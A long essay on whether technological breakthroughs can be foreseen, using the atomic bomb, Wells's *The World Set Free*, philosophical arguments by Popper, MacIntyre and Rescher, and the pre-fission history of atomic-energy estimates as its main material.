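# Foreseeing Technological Breakthroughs: Nuclear Weapons, Other Cases, and the Use of Historical Analogies

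## What it means to foresee a technology

Technological forecasting means trying to predict, before a technology exists, whether people will be able to build it, what it will do and when it will arrive. A forecaster can predict gradual improvements by extending a trend. A breakthrough usually has no trend to extend, because nobody has built anything like it, so the forecaster has to draw on physics, nature or the record of earlier inventions. The atomic bomb is a common example. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) describes it as among the best-studied cases of a technology that altered world affairs, and one whose importance its developers understood from the start.

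In *The World Set Free*, the British novelist H. G. Wells (1914) imagined a world war in which airmen drop "atomic bombs" on Paris and Berlin. Yet most Americans first learned that such a weapon existed from the White House's *Press Release Alerting the Nation About the Atomic Bomb* (1945), issued on 6 August, the day the United States destroyed Hiroshima with one. More than 65,000 people were then running the plants that supplied the project, and few of them knew what they were producing.

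Secrecy explains only part of the surprise, because the essential physics was public for a while. Ord recounts that in March and April 1939 a French team published results in *Nature* that made a large release of nuclear energy look possible, and that on 29 April the *New York Times* ran an article about the prospect of very large explosions. An attentive reader that spring had good reason to think a bomb might be possible, but almost no way of telling whether one would be built within five years, within fifty, or at all.

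The Manhattan Project was the wartime programme in which the United States built the first atomic bombs, under Army direction, between September 1942 and August 1945. At its peak, in June 1944, it employed about 125,000 people. The whole American effort since the discovery of fission in December 1938 cost $1.83 billion, or about $30 billion in 2016 money. Some writers use the project's name for all six and a half years since that discovery, which affects comparisons of its speed with that of other efforts.

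### The physics in brief

Every atom has a small, dense core called the nucleus, made of protons, which carry an electric charge, and neutrons, which do not. The number of protons determines the chemical element, and uranium always has 92. The number of neutrons can vary, and atoms of the same element with different numbers of neutrons are called isotopes. Uranium-235, the isotope that matters most here, has 143 neutrons (92 + 143 = 235) and makes up only about 0.7% of natural uranium, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *What is a Chain Reaction?*. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. The two isotopes behave alike in chemical reactions, so separating them is slow and expensive. By Ord's account, it took about 60% of the Manhattan Project's budget.

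Uranium is radioactive, which means its nuclei break down by themselves and give off energy. They break down so slowly that half of any quantity of uranium-235 will remain after 700 million years. Fission is a different, fast process in which a neutron strikes a nucleus and splits it into large fragments, releasing a good deal of energy. The German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann produced the first clear evidence of fission in December 1938, and the physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained it within weeks.

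Fission matters for weapons because the splitting nucleus also releases neutrons, usually two or three according to the commission's *Full-Text Glossary*. These can split other nuclei, and if each fission causes at least one more on average, the result is a chain reaction. One fission releases far too little energy to notice, and Ord puts the necessary multiplication at a factor of more than 10²⁰ (a one followed by twenty zeros). If every fission causes two more, 67 doublings are enough to turn one fission into about 1.5 × 10²⁰. Reactor operators hold the reaction steady by absorbing the surplus neutrons, whereas in a bomb it grows unchecked.

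A chain reaction can sustain itself only if there is enough material. In a small lump of uranium, too many neutrons escape through the surface before they hit a nucleus. A larger lump has less surface relative to its volume, so it loses a smaller share of its neutrons. The critical mass is the smallest amount of material that can sustain the reaction, and in 1939 nobody knew how large it was.

### Five things a forecast can state

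Asking whether someone "predicted" the atomic bomb raises several questions, because a forecast can make separate claims about whether a technology is possible, how powerful it would be, what mechanism (the specific process, not its result) it would use, what it would cost, when it would come, and what it would do to society. A forecaster can be right about one of these and badly wrong about another.

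Wells was right that atomic energy could be released. According to the White House, scientists before 1939 generally accepted that this was possible in theory, but "no one knew any practical method of doing it". A prediction in principle is a justified claim that a technology is possible, made before anyone knows how to build it. The White House account somewhat overstates the agreement among scientists, though. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Early Atomic Science* (2014), Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, publicly criticized the idea of atomic power in 1933, and a report of his speech set the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thinking about chain reactions.

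Wells got the mechanism wrong, and this made his forecast of the weapon's power wrong too. His bombs contain an invented element. A chemical trigger speeds up its radioactive decay, which then continues for weeks, releasing half the energy in the first seventeen days. The bombs burrow into the ground and burn like small volcanoes. The Hiroshima bomb released the energy of about 13,000 tons of TNT, by Ord's figure, almost at once. Wells understood that a small amount of matter held an enormous store of energy, but a weapon's force depends on how fast the energy is released, and predicting that requires knowing the process.

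People can understand how a technology works and still badly misjudge its cost. In July 1941, when fission was already understood, a British government committee code-named MAUD reported on a uranium bomb. Its estimate of the explosive yield was within about a factor of four of the Hiroshima bomb's, but its estimate of the uranium plant's cost was too low by a factor of more than forty. A small group could calculate the yield on paper from physics, but the cost depended on industrial processes that nobody had yet run at full scale.

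Dates are harder to score, because forecasters do not always mean them. Wells put the laboratory discovery in 1933, the first commercial engines in 1953 and the war in 1956. In a 1921 preface he called himself "rather a slow prophet" and said he had delayed the war partly to give his fictional chemist time to finish. He added that 2056 might do as well as 1956. Since he chose dates to suit the plot, he deserves little blame for placing the war eleven years too late, or credit for placing the discovery in 1933, the year of Szilard's idea.

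Wells was least accurate about social effects, which he cared about most. His atomic engines are cheap from the start, and within three years they ruin the coal and oil industries, throw millions out of work and set off a financial panic. But in August 1945 the White House said that atomic power could not yet compete commercially with coal, oil or falling water. Wells also expected the new weapons to end the sovereign state, which they have not done.

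### Anchors

A prediction in principle differs from a lucky guess because it has an anchor, which is a known fact that supports a prediction about something not yet built. There are three kinds of anchors.

A measured quantity is the most direct basis for foresight. In Wells's novel, a professor holds up a bottle containing about fourteen ounces of uranium and tells his audience that its atoms hold at least as much energy as 160 tons of coal. Scientists could already work out figures of this kind by measuring the heat that radioactive substances give off and estimating how long the supply would last. The scale was about right. The Department of Energy's *DOE Explains...Nuclear Fission* equates the energy of an egg-sized uranium fuel pellet with that of 88 tons of coal. Such a measurement establishes that the energy is there, but not that anyone can release it faster, and Wells's professor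 admits that nobody has any idea how to do so.

A physical law can anchor a forecast by setting limits. Albert Einstein's equation E = mc² gives the energy E that corresponds to a mass m, where c is the speed of light, about 3 × 10⁸ metres per second. Converting one gram of matter entirely into energy would therefore yield 0.001 × (3 × 10⁸)² = 9 × 10¹³ joules, roughly the energy of 21,500 tons of TNT. No device can get more than that from a gram of matter. The Hiroshima bomb converted well under a gram. A forecaster who knows only this limit cannot tell whether any practical machine will come near it. Other laws rule out some machines altogether. Conservation of energy, for example, is enough to dismiss a perpetual motion machine without examining its design.

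The third kind is a natural example, something in nature that already does what the technology would do. Birds fly, so flight by objects heavier than air is possible. The Sun has shone for far longer than any chemical fuel could last, so it must have another source of energy. Natural examples are persuasive evidence that something is possible, but they often mislead people about the mechanism. President Truman's statement on Hiroshima described the bomb as using "the force from which the sun draws its power", which is only loosely true. The Sun runs on fusion, the joining of light nuclei, while the Hiroshima bomb worked by splitting heavy ones. Similarly, aeroplanes do not flap their wings as birds do. People can also draw the opposite lesson from a natural example, like the headmaster in Wells's novel who thinks that nobody who has shot grouse on the wing could believe that a man will ever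 fly.

All three kinds of anchor mainly help forecasters judge whether a technology is possible and how powerful it could be at most. They are much less useful for estimating cost and timing, for which forecasters tend to look to earlier projects.

### Inside view and outside view

In *Beware the 'inside view'*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman tells how he learned to do this. In the 1970s he assembled a team in Israel to write a school textbook on judgement and decision making. After about a year he asked everyone to write down how long they thought it would take to finish a draft. The answers clustered around two years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, how similar teams had fared from the same stage. Fox, whose own estimate had been as optimistic as the others, realised that about 40% had never finished and that none he could think of had finished in less than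 seven years. He also rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. The book took eight more years, and the ministry that had wanted it never used it.

The team's first estimate was an inside view, a forecast based on the details of the case itself. It drew on the chapters written and the chapters left, with a few months added for safety. Fox's answer gave them an outside view, a forecast based on how similar cases turned out. Those cases are the reference class, here other teams writing a curriculum from scratch. The base rate is how often something happens within that class, and here 40% of the teams failed. Kahneman recommends starting from the figures for the class and then adjusting for what is special about the case. The EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* records that people have since stretched both terms to cover other contrasts, but in the original sense an outside view always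 needs an identifiable class of past cases.

Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's forecast a fluke, not proof of the method, and says the reference class must be "properly chosen". Choosing one is easy enough for textbooks, but it may be the whole difficulty in forecasting a technology without precedent. A forecaster in 1939 could have grouped the atomic bomb with the wonder weapons that inventors offer to governments in wartime, with laboratory effects on their way to industrial use, or with very large construction projects. Each class would have suggested a different chance of success and a different date, and the method does not determine which to use.

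Often the "class" contains only one case, and the forecast becomes an analogy. Wells wrote that radio waves were known for twenty years before Guglielmo Marconi made them useful, and that "in the same way" atomic energy would need twenty years to get from laboratory to industry. His estimate was fairly good for electricity, since the first nuclear power station to supply a public grid opened in the Soviet Union in 1954, some fifteen years after the discovery of fission. It was far too long for the bomb, which took only six and a half years because of the war and nearly two billion dollars of spending. Those conditions are a disanalogy, a difference between two compared cases that weakens an inference from one to the other. Ord, who studied the bomb for what it might teach developers of artificial intelligence, synthetic biology and nanotechnology, lists several more, including that those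 technologies are not weapons and that companies may build them. He suggests reading the history as another traveller's account of a nearby country, and warns against using it as a map.

### Kinds of evidence

Different kinds of evidence bear on different questions about foresight. Some philosophers have argued that nobody can predict a genuinely new idea without already having it. If they are right, no amount of data will remove this limit on foresight, and the remaining question is which of the five claims it affects. The history of atomic energy before 1938 tests how far scientists could get with anchors alone. The estimates that followed the discovery of fission test what a known mechanism adds, and how soon.

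The atomic bomb may be an unusual case, so it helps to look at other inventions that people inferred from physical law or from nature, and at some that hardly anyone foresaw. Scored collections of past forecasts give a base rate for how often forecasters have been right. Psychologists have run experiments on whether analogies improve people's forecasts. Counts of discontinuities, advances that put some measure far ahead of its earlier trend, help with the narrower question of how often to expect another jump like the one in 1945. The answers have a practical use because people are already drawing conclusions about artificial intelligence from the Manhattan Project.

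## Philosophical arguments that new ideas cannot be predicted

The philosopher of science Karl Popper argued in 1957 that nobody can predict how scientific knowledge will grow, and that nobody can therefore predict the course of history. Alasdair MacIntyre and Nicholas Rescher later made related arguments about inventions and scientific discoveries. All three start from the premise that anyone who could fully describe a future idea would already have it, so the idea would no longer be a future one. These arguments affect some parts of a technological forecast much more than others. If they ruled out all foresight of new inventions, Wells's atomic bombs could only have been a lucky guess, with or without an anchor.

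### Popper's argument from the growth of knowledge

Popper was attacking historicism, his name for the view that the social sciences should predict the course of history and can do so by discovering its laws. Marxism was a leading example. He had worked out the main lines of his criticism by 1935, but in the preface to Popper's *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) he admitted that he had shown only that historicism was a poor method and had not actually refuted it. The preface offers a refutation in five steps:

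1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theoretical history, meaning a science of historical development comparable to theoretical physics.
5. Historicists aim at such a science, so their aim is mistaken.

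Popper's first premise is that the growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history, and technology is one way it does so. He thought that even people who regard ideas as by-products of material conditions would have to accept this premise, and the atomic bomb makes it hard to deny. Nobody in 1930 could have worked out how the war in the Pacific would end without some idea of what physicists would discover in 1938.

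The argument depends mainly on the claim that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge. Popper's short reason is that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". He found this convincing but said that it was not a logical proof. In a longer proof, published elsewhere, he argued that no scientific predictor, human or mechanical, can predict its own future results by scientific methods, because it can work out the result only after the event has happened. Popper extended this to groups of predictors that study one another, and concluded that no society can scientifically predict its own future knowledge.

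Suppose a computer will need until Friday to calculate a digit of pi that nobody has calculated before. It could announce the digit on Monday only with a faster method, which would mean finishing the calculation by Monday. Its operator can still predict on Monday that the output will be a digit from 0 to 9, that it will arrive on Friday, and that the calculation will use a certain amount of electricity. Similarly, a forecast of a new technology can try to state the new idea itself, or only facts about its development, such as the resources it will require. Popper conceded that his proof was rather formal and that readers might suspect it had no real importance.

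Popper also wrote that his argument is compatible with testing a social theory, such as one in economics, by predicting that certain things will happen under certain conditions. It rules out predicting historical events only so far as the growth of knowledge can influence them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he distinguished conditional predictions, which have the form "if X takes place, then Y will take place", from unconditional prophecies, which say only that Y will take place. He considered conditional predictions the normal kind in science. Astronomers can prophesy eclipses because the solar system, unlike human societies, is isolated, stable and repetitive, so they know that the conditions in their laws will continue to hold.

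A prediction in principle is usually conditional. Wells's professor is in effect claiming that if anyone finds a way to release the energy in his bottle of uranium, it will do the work of many tons of coal. Popper's argument allows this claim because it rests on measurements that scientists had already made. But the argument rules out a scientific prediction that somebody will find the way by 1933, because that would be a forecast of what people will come to know.

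Popper also distrusted trends, which forecasters of gradual progress rely on. Unlike a law of physics, which holds everywhere, a trend belongs to one period of history and can stop or reverse when the conditions that produced it change. Popper thought that historicists had confused the two, and he named technical progress as one of the trends that misled them. A forecaster who extends a curve therefore needs some explanation of what has been driving it.

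### Whether the premise is true only by definition

David Gordon argues in *Popper and the Course of History* (Mises Wire) that Popper's central claim is empty. People will presumably keep much of today's mathematics and science, so part of what they will know in the future is easy to predict. Gordon accepts that Popper meant only knowledge that nobody has yet, but says this is where the argument goes wrong. If "future knowledge" means knowledge that nobody has now, it is true by definition that nobody has it now. When someone correctly predicts what scientists will believe in fifty years, what they predicted stops counting as future knowledge because they already know it. The definition leaves open how many such predictions people can make.

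Gordon compares Popper to a professor who tells students that they will get some exam questions wrong, because nobody can know an answer they don't know. The reason is true, but the students may know every answer on the exam.

The discovery of Neptune is a good test of his objection. In the 1840s John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier noticed that Uranus was not moving as Newton's laws required, and each calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to explain the difference. In 1846 Johann Galle looked from the Berlin observatory and found the planet close to the calculated place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the case as a famous test of Newton's theory, but it is also an example of people foreseeing a discovery. A strict follower of Popper could reply that Le Verrier already had the knowledge and that Galle merely confirmed it. That reply preserves the premise,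 but the premise then no longer rules out predictions like Le Verrier's, which are the kind forecasters want to make.

Gordon expects many more surprises, because nobody anticipated an enormous amount of what we now know. But he regards this as a conjecture from experience, whereas Popper claimed to have established it by logic. The difference matters for forecasting because a logical barrier would be the same in every field, while experience may show that some fields surprise their experts constantly and others rarely. Gordon adds that even a successful version of Popper's argument would only rule out knowing *all* the important developments to come. Somebody could know that one particular machine is possible while being ignorant of nearly everything else physicists will discover in the next century.

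In *Predictability and the growth of knowledge* (*Synthese*, 2004), Eerik Lagerspetz reconstructs Popper's argument and defends it against some of its critics, but also contends that it rests on a weak form of historicism. That assumption may enter because the argument needs knowledge to keep growing and shaping events, and both are general claims about the course of history. A defender can answer Gordon by stating these claims openly and supporting them with the record of past science. I think this saves most of Popper's case against Marxism, but as a well-supported generalisation rather than the strictly logical argument he had promised.

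Richard McDonough gives a version of Popper's basic idea that is more useful to forecasters. He argues that advances in knowledge that nobody could have foreseen might upset any prediction about human development. Some forecasts are more vulnerable to this than others. A forecast of how much coal the world would burn in 2000 could have been upset by later discoveries about oil, gas or uranium. A justified claim that some device is physically possible is much safer, because a new discovery could make it false only by overturning the knowledge that justifies it.

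### MacIntyre and the wheel

MacIntyre attended Popper's lectures as a student in London in the 1940s, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre*, and became a persistent critic of determinist social science. In *After Virtue* (1981), he asks why social scientists' generalisations have so little predictive power. Part of his answer is that human affairs contain several permanent sources of unpredictability. One is radical conceptual innovation, a discovery that cannot be stated in the concepts available before it.

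His example, which he credits to Popper, is a conversation in the Old Stone Age. One speaker predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within the next ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first speaker struggles to describe a rim, a hub, spokes and an axle, and then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because he has just invented it himself. Predicting the invention requires saying what it is, which amounts to inventing it.

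This argument is better than Popper's because it is narrower. Neptune is not a counterexample, since astronomers already had the concept of a planet. Gordon's objection is also much weaker here, because whether a discovery required a new concept is a question about the history of science, and the answer varies from case to case. MacIntyre also distinguishes prediction from explanation. Historians may be able to explain very well why people invented the wheel when they did, even though nobody could have predicted it.

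The wheel is a convenient example, however, because once the Stone Age speaker has described one, a woodworker could probably make it. With most modern technologies, the idea comes years before a working version. Szilard thought of a neutron chain reaction in 1933, and the first atomic bomb exploded twelve years later. Anyone who knew of his idea in 1934 could have predicted a bomb without having invented one. MacIntyre's argument rules out predicting when somebody will first have the concept, but it doesn't apply to forecasts made between then and the finished machine.

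It also assumes that a forecaster must identify an invention by describing how it is built. The Stone Age speaker could have predicted instead that somebody would find a way for one person to move a load that then took five. The listener would have understood this prediction, and nobody would yet have invented the wheel.

### Rescher on detail and security

*The problem of future knowledge* (Rescher, 2012, *Mind & Society*) applies the point about concepts to the whole of science. Ancient scientists did not know the half-life of californium, a radioactive element, and could not have understood it if told. Newton could not have understood quantum physics without first learning a great deal of later science. Even with ordinary objects such as swords, which people in antiquity used every day, they did not know that the metal contained carbon or conducted electricity, because they had neither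 concept.

Rescher concludes that forecasters cannot predict even the questions that later scientists will ask, since most of today's questions could not have been raised a generation ago. Answering old questions raises new ones, sometimes by accident. While studying chicken cholera, Louis Pasteur mistakenly inoculated some chickens with a weak culture, and they fell ill but recovered. When he later gave them a fresh culture strong enough to kill an ordinary chicken, they stayed healthy. This led him to study protection by weakened strains, which he had not set out to investigate.

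Some philosophers have expected science to become more predictable as it matures. Charles Sanders Peirce thought that later discoveries would matter less and less, like further decimal places of a roughly known number. Rescher replies that major advances change the framework of a science, not just the precision of its figures. He also denies that anyone can estimate how much remains to be discovered. Geologists can estimate the undiscovered gold in the Earth because they know how big the Earth is, but nobody knows how much there is to know in total.

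He accepts that some forecasts of science have value, because a forecaster may be able to say *that* scientists will solve a problem, though not *how*. He explains this by a general trade-off between the detail of an estimate and its security, or how sure one can be of it. Someone who looks at a tree and guesses that it is about 25 feet high can be quite sure that it is between 20 and 30 feet, virtually certain that it is between 15 and 35, and completely certain that it is between one inch and 100 yards.

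If one statement entails another, it cannot be the more probable of the two. "Somebody will release atomic energy by splitting uranium" entails "somebody will release atomic energy", so on any given evidence the shorter forecast is at least as likely to be true. Every added detail about the mechanism, the builder or the date is another way to be wrong. Rescher's confident forecast that future science will predict and control nature better than present science does is so general that it is probably right, but a government could do very little with it.

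The trade-off holds only while the evidence stays the same, as Rescher acknowledges with the phrase "other things being equal". Somebody who measures the tree with a tape can give its height to the inch and be surer of it than they were of the range from 20 to 30 feet. Le Verrier's prediction was both detailed and well supported because he had Newton's laws and good observations of Uranus. An anchor gives a technological forecast the same kind of support. Einstein's equation, for example, sets a definite limit on the energy in a gram of matter, and physicists are about as sure of that limit as they are of anything. The trade-off therefore sets no fixed limit on how much detail forecasters can justify, and it gives them a reason to look for better evidence.

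Rescher's claim that the most important innovations are the least predictable is weaker. He says that unpredictability is a key component of importance. If so, the claim is partly true by definition, much as Gordon says of Popper's premise. Judged by its effects, the atomic bomb was as important as almost any invention of the century, yet a novelist had named it three decades earlier. Rescher makes a better point when he quotes the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead's observation that really new ideas nearly always look somewhat foolish at first. Forecasters may dismiss a correct prediction because it sounds like science fiction, but this is an error of judgement that better forecasters could avoid.

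Rescher's main evidence that even well-qualified scientists forecast badly also comes from atomic energy. The chemist Frederick Soddy had speculated about atomic bombs in his book *Science and Life*, and the Nobel laureate physicist Robert Millikan answered that any appreciable amount of subatomic energy to tap was "highly improbable". Rescher dates Soddy's book to 1950, but it came out in 1920, and Millikan was writing around 1930, before anyone had discovered fission.

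With the dates corrected, the example supports Rescher less than he supposes. Millikan was badly wrong, but he understood what Soddy was suggesting and denied it on the evidence he had. This was an ordinary scientific error, which more evidence can correct. An ancient philosopher who heard about californium, by contrast, would lack the concepts needed to understand the claim.

### Predicting what a device will do

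Gordon mentions, but does not pursue, the reply to Popper that some people at the beginning of the twentieth century predicted television without understanding how to make a television set. This reply deserves more attention because it distinguishes what a device does from how it works, and the arguments of MacIntyre and Rescher apply mainly to how it works.

Television shows that people can imagine a device before anyone has thought of its mechanism. In December 1878 the British magazine *Punch* printed a cartoon of an "Edison's telephonoscope", in which a couple at home in London watch a game of tennis in Ceylon on a screen above the mantelpiece and talk to one of the players. The telephone, then two years old, carried sound along a wire, so it was natural to imagine a machine that carried pictures too. The television sets that people later bought drew their pictures with a beam of electrons,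 and physicists did not discover the electron until 1897. The cartoonist therefore described the use of television quite accurately when nobody had the concept on which its mechanism would depend. The drawing was a joke, and it gave no reason to believe that such a machine was possible.

The wheel's effect is harder to separate from its mechanism, since the wheel is nearly all mechanism. Even so, a Stone Age forecaster could have described the effect in familiar terms. Someone who had seen a log roll downhill would even have had some evidence that round things are easy to move, and so a starting point for a forecast.

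Wells could base his atomic bomb on the measured energy of radioactive substances. When he published *The World Set Free* in 1914, nobody had the concepts of the neutron, the neutron chain reaction or nuclear fission, so he had to make up a mechanism. He could still write about a bomb that drew on the energy inside atoms and could destroy a city, because this required only the ideas of a bomb, a city and atomic energy, all of which his readers had.

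His made-up mechanism led him to expect a slow burn instead of an explosion. He already had the concepts to avoid this mistake, since he could have written in the same vocabulary that the bombs released all their energy at once, but he lacked evidence for choosing between a slow release and a fast one. A forecaster who does not know how a device will work may therefore predict its effects badly, but neither MacIntyre nor Rescher gives a reason why such a forecast must fail.

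The three arguments support only a limit on predicting mechanisms. Nobody can describe a mechanism that depends on a new concept until somebody has that concept. Forecasters can still predict that a technology is possible, or what it would do, as long as they can state the prediction in existing terms. The limit can indirectly affect cost estimates. In 1900 nobody could have estimated the cost of separating the isotopes of uranium, later the largest item in the Manhattan Project's budget, because nobody knew that elements had isotopes. Dates are similarly hard to predict when they depend on a discovery that nobody can yet describe.

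The limit also applies only until someone has the concept. After that, a forecaster can reason about machines that are still far beyond anyone's ability to build. People do this in exploratory engineering, where they analyze designs that known physics allows but present tools cannot make. Such work can cover only the devices that somebody thinks to ask about. If Rescher is right that nobody can measure how much remains undiscovered, nobody can say how much of future technology a list of foreseeable inventions leaves out.

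## What could be inferred about atomic energy before fission

Physicists knew roughly how much energy atoms contain about 35 years before anyone knew how to release it quickly. A dispute about the age of the Sun had hinted at this energy, and physicists then worked out its size from the heat radium gives off and the masses of atoms. By 1934 two physicists had thought of a process that might release it fast enough for a bomb. If Popper was right, nobody could have predicted these discoveries, but each discovery, once made, supported some forecasts.

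### The age of the Sun

In the nineteenth century the best explanation of sunlight was that the Sun was shrinking. Hermann von Helmholtz and William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, reasoned that gravity would heat the Sun's material as it fell inward. This explanation limited how long the Sun could have been shining. Gathering a uniform ball of mass M and radius R from widely scattered material releases an energy of

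E = (3/5) × GM²/R

where G is the constant in Newton's law of gravity. For the Sun this comes to about 2.3 × 10⁴¹ joules. The Sun gives off about 1.2 × 10³⁴ joules a year, so the whole supply would last 19 million years at the present rate.

Geologists needed more time than that, because rivers wear away rock and lay down sediment slowly. In 1862 Kelvin had allowed that the Sun might have shone for up to 100 million years, and perhaps longer. He added that it could not keep shining for many million years more unless "sources now unknown to us" supplied it. He later allowed less time for the past. His 1897 address, *The Age of the Earth as an Abode Fitted for Life*, put the hardening of the Earth's surface between 20 and 40 million years ago, and probably nearer 20.

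In 1899 the American geologist Thomas Chamberlin objected, in *Lord Kelvin's Address on the Age of the Earth*, that Kelvin's limit held only if physicists knew every source of the Sun's heat. Nobody knew the internal structure of atoms. Chamberlin thought they might be complicated and "the seats of enormous energies", and that conditions at the Sun's centre might release some of this energy. He also took what would now be called an outside view. Scientists had once accepted that the Sun burned chemically, and later that falling meteors heated it. Both theories had failed, so the contraction theory might fail too.

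Chamberlin offered this as one of several ways to resolve the conflict over dates, though it reads like a prediction of nuclear energy. He also suggested that the Sun might have spent its heat more slowly in the past, that extra carbon dioxide might have kept the Earth warm, and that the Earth might have grown gradually from meteorites whose impacts supplied the heat. The conflict was good evidence that somebody had made a wrong assumption, but it didn't show which one, and nobody in 1899 could say how much energy an atom held.

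### The heat of radium

Marie and Pierre Curie announced their discovery of radium in 1898, and in 1903 Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde measured the heat it gave off. A gram produced about 100 calories an hour, enough to melt slightly more than its own weight of ice, and it kept doing so without any visible change. Calculating the total energy also required working out how long the heat would last.

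Ernest Rutherford and the chemist Frederick Soddy provided the theory for this. Working in Montreal, they found that the atoms of a radioactive element change into atoms of another element at a characteristic rate. If a sample starts with N₀ atoms, the number left after a time t is

N = N₀e^(−λt)

where the decay constant λ depends only on the element. An atom lasts for a time 1/λ on average, and the total heat equals the starting rate multiplied by this average life. Half of any quantity of radium decays in about 1,600 years, which makes the average life about 2,300 years. The sum is then

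100 calories per hour × 8,766 hours per year × 2,300 years ≈ 2 billion calories per gram.

Radium holds some two million times as much energy as the same weight of TNT, which releases about 1,000 calories per gram. The figure for radium includes heat from the short-lived elements it turns into.

According to the historian of science Helge Kragh (2012), in *Rutherford, Radioactivity, and the Atomic Nucleus*, Rutherford and Soddy calculated in 1903 that a gram of radium gives out at least 15,000 calories a year. This minimum is only about a sixtieth of the rate that Curie and Laborde measured. They thought the total over radium's whole life might be between one billion and ten billion calories, a range that includes the figure above.

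The figure for the total energy stored in radium depended as much on the theory that atoms were changing into other atoms as on the measurement. Kragh notes that French specialists, including Curie and Laborde, refused to commit to that theory. If radium had instead been absorbing energy from its surroundings and releasing it, there would have been no stored energy to calculate.

Rutherford and Soddy supposed that every atom contained "atomic energy", and wrote that the Sun's heat was no longer fundamentally difficult to explain if its atoms could release some of this energy. They had measured only radioactive elements, so their claim about other elements was a guess. But radium behaves like an ordinary metal in chemical reactions, so it would have been odd if it alone contained this energy.

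Their decay law also made the puzzle of the Sun much harder to dismiss. Bertram Boltwood, an American chemist who worked with Rutherford, found that uranium eventually turns into lead. He compared the amounts of the two in old rocks and concluded that the Earth was probably more than a billion years old. Geologists and physicists could adjust their assumptions to argue over a gap of a factor of three or four, but the gap was now a factor of about fifty.

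None of this gave anyone a way to speed up the release of the energy. A gram of TNT releases 1,000 calories in a tiny fraction of a second, while a gram of radium takes ten hours to release the same amount. Experimenters heated and cooled radioactive substances and combined them with other chemicals, but the rate of decay stayed the same. The decay law contains no temperature, pressure or other quantity that an engineer could adjust.

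Soddy saw the military importance almost at once. In a 1904 lecture to British army engineers, he said that all heavy matter probably held about as much energy as radium, and that anyone who found the lever controlling its release would have a weapon that could destroy the Earth. Rutherford had joked the year before about a detonator that might send a wave of disintegration through ordinary matter. Neither man could say what would trigger the release. But Soddy was right to pick out heavy matter, since the bombs of 1945 used uranium and plutonium.

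### Wells's bomb and the decay law

Soddy explained radioactivity to the public in *The Interpretation of Radium* (1909), and Wells built his novel on it. The reviewer in Scientific American's *H. G. Wells Envisions Atomic Bomb 30 Years ahead of Time* (1914) named Soddy's book as the inspiration for the novel's atomic bomb. Radioactive substances release energy as they decay, the reviewer explained, so the results would be tremendous if the decay could happen with explosive rapidity. The reviewer thought Wells presented his bomb so confidently that he "almost convinces one it exists".

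But Wells's bomb releases its energy over weeks. It releases half in the first seventeen days, half of the remainder in the next seventeen, and so on, following Rutherford and Soddy's decay law with a larger decay constant. Wells had sped up radioactive decay, the only kind of atomic energy release anyone had observed.

With a half-life of seventeen days, or about 1.5 million seconds, the bomb's material releases about one part in 2.1 million of its energy in the first second. If it holds two million times as much energy per gram as TNT, as radium does, each gram releases about as much energy in that second as a gram of TNT does when it explodes, and then goes on releasing energy at a slowly falling rate. The bomb would therefore give off intense heat for weeks but would be a poor explosive. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016), a catalogue of early attempts to deal with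 future dangers, points out that such bombs would keep burning and make old battlefields uninhabitable.

The chain reaction in a fission bomb keeps growing, so most of the energy comes from the last few generations of fissions, and the whole reaction takes about a millionth of a second. Wells would have needed the idea of an atomic process that multiplies itself to predict a blast. Rutherford's joke came close to this idea, but no physicist in 1914 knew of a process that could work that way.

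### The masses of atoms

Physicists later found that they could also measure the energy stored in atoms by weighing them. Around 1920 Francis Aston, at Cambridge, used an instrument that separates atoms by mass to show that a helium atom weighs slightly less than four hydrogen atoms. On the scale then in use, hydrogen weighed 1.008 and helium 4.00. Four hydrogen atoms weighed 4.032, so if they combined into helium, about 0.8% of their mass would disappear. By Einstein's equation, each gram of hydrogen would release 0.008 × 9 × 10¹³ joules, or about 170 billion calories.

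In August 1920 the astronomer Arthur Eddington told the British Association's yearly meeting of scientists that the energy released when hydrogen combines into heavier elements could be what keeps the stars hot. He calculated that hydrogen would supply enough energy even if it made up only 5% of a star's mass. That much hydrogen would last the Sun about six billion years at the present rate, compared with 19 million years if the Sun got its heat from contracting. Eddington added that if the stars really used this energy, people had come a little closer to controlling it, for their well-being or for their suicide.

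He had a much better case than Chamberlin because he had two lines of evidence that supported each other. Aston's masses gave the amount of energy, and the Sun was apparently releasing it. But hydrogen nuclei repel one another, and nobody knew how they could join. Kragh (2016) describes Hans Bethe's theory of 1939 as the turning point. When Bethe received the Nobel Prize for it in 1967, the physicist Oskar Klein said in the presentation speech that it had finally solved an age-old riddle. Forecasters who relied on the Sun thus had good evidence of the energy about two decades before anyone could explain the process.

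Aston's later measurements, published in 1927, implied that atoms of medium weight, such as iron, have the least mass per particle. Light atoms can therefore release energy by joining, and very heavy ones, such as uranium, by splitting into medium-weight ones. In principle, a physicist could have used such figures to make a fairly accurate estimate of the energy of fission a decade before its discovery. Hardly anybody had a reason to try, because nobody knew of a nucleus that split in this way.

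The amounts of energy compare as follows:

| Process | When physicists could estimate it | Calories per gram | Multiple of TNT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decay of radium | 1903 | 2 billion | 2 million |
| Fission of uranium-235 | 1939 | 20 billion | 20 million |
| Joining hydrogen into helium | 1920 | 170 billion | 170 million |
| Complete conversion of mass | 1905 | 21.5 trillion | 21.5 billion |

The radium figure was within about a factor of ten of the energy of fission, even though it came from a different process in a different element.

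### Rutherford's "moonshine"

By 1933 physicists could deliberately release nuclear energy, one atom at a time. In 1932 John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, who worked under Rutherford at Cambridge, had split lithium nuclei with a beam of protons. Each split released far more energy than the proton had carried. But at 250,000 volts only about one proton in a billion had any effect, so the total energy released was less than a ten-millionth of the energy in the beam.

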